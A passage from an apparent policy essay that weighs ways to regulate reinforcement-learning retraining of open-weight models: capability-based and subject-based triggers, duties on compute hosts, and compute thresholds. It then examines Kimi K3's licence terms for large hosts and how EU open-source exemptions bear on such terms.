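A law could instead require extra safeguards when a model's measured abilities change. A framework proposed in the same collection as Erben and colleagues' study would treat modified models as new ones based on changes in their behaviour. This is closer to what regulators want to know, but the result depends heavily on the test. Composer 2's gain on SWE-bench Multilingual, for example, was 8.6 or 0.7 points depending on who had measured the starting model. If a gain of 5 points triggered a legal duty, whether Cursor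 had that duty would depend on the baseline. A regulator would have to specify the harness, the number of attempts and how to deal with refusals. Testing the finished model also comes too late to ensure that anyone monitored the training.

A second option is a trigger based on the subject of the training. A trainer who uses tasks in offensive hacking or virology would have to test the model before and after RL, however little compute the run takes. Trainers know their tasks in advance, so this rule would be easy to apply. It would have covered training like OpenAI's 264 hacking challenges. But it would miss a coding company whose ordinary debugging tasks also make its model better at finding security flaws. It would also affect many defensive projects, such as Cisco's model for classifying vulnerabilities, unless lawmakers drew the boundary carefully.

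Legislators could also impose duties on companies that host training. Erben and colleagues note that compute providers may be able to verify how much compute a developer used without access to proprietary information. A host could then report unusually large runs without reading its customers' data. Testing checkpoints would reveal more but require more access, and hosts don't all see the same parts of a run. A related question already arises under the guidelines when someone fine-tunes a model through a hosted service, because control of the weights may help decide who counts as the modifier. Duties on hosts would not cover training on private hardware, and a customer could divide a large run among several companies.

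Compute is still worth keeping as part of a rule. Trainers can plan around a single number, and most students and small laboratories can tell from it that they have no duties. It would probably work better for selecting starting models than for measuring modifications. A law could use pretraining compute to identify the most capable open-weight models, then require tests from anyone who trains one of them on hazardous tasks or publishes a heavily retrained version. The publication condition would cover general coding models that a subject-based rule misses, though a malicious trainer could still ignore both conditions.

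### Kimi K3's licence

A licence can impose duties that the law doesn't. The Indian Express reports that Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 under a custom licence based largely on the permissive MIT licence, with extra terms for larger businesses.

One term covers "model as a service" companies, which give others access to a language model or to fine-tuning, with meaningful control over its inputs, parameters or training data. If such a company or any of its affiliates has more than $20 million in annual revenue, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before using K3, or anything derived from it, commercially. This term would normally cover a large host that let customers run RL on K3. The definition excludes models embedded in particular features, so it would not cover a company that only offers its retrained K3 inside a finished product.

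Another term requires a company with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K3" prominently in any commercial product that uses the model. If Harvey reached either level, lawyers using Tenet would see which model it came from. Cursor did not name the base model when it launched Composer 2, which was built on K2.5. Both terms exempt purely internal use and use through Moonshot AI's own products or certified partners.

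The terms that The Indian Express describes protect Moonshot AI's revenue and reputation. They do not require a trainer to monitor RL, test the result for dangerous capabilities or report anything to the company. But the requirement for a separate agreement gives Moonshot AI some influence over the large hosts that may hold other people's training checkpoints. The company could make a short hazard test a condition of offering RL on K3. It would have much less influence over a company that trains privately, and almost none over an attacker.

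EU rules may discourage developers from adding such duties to public licences. For a model without systemic risk, a developer loses the open-source exemptions if its licence sets limits based on the number of users or requires separate commercial licences, as K3's does. The European Commission accepts proportionate safety terms that restrict dangerous uses. But it expects an open-source licence to let anyone modify the model without payment "or other restrictions", so a requirement to monitor every RL run might disqualify the licence. A developer could probably ban hazardous training and keep the exemptions, but it would have no way of knowing whether people training the model privately obeyed the ban.
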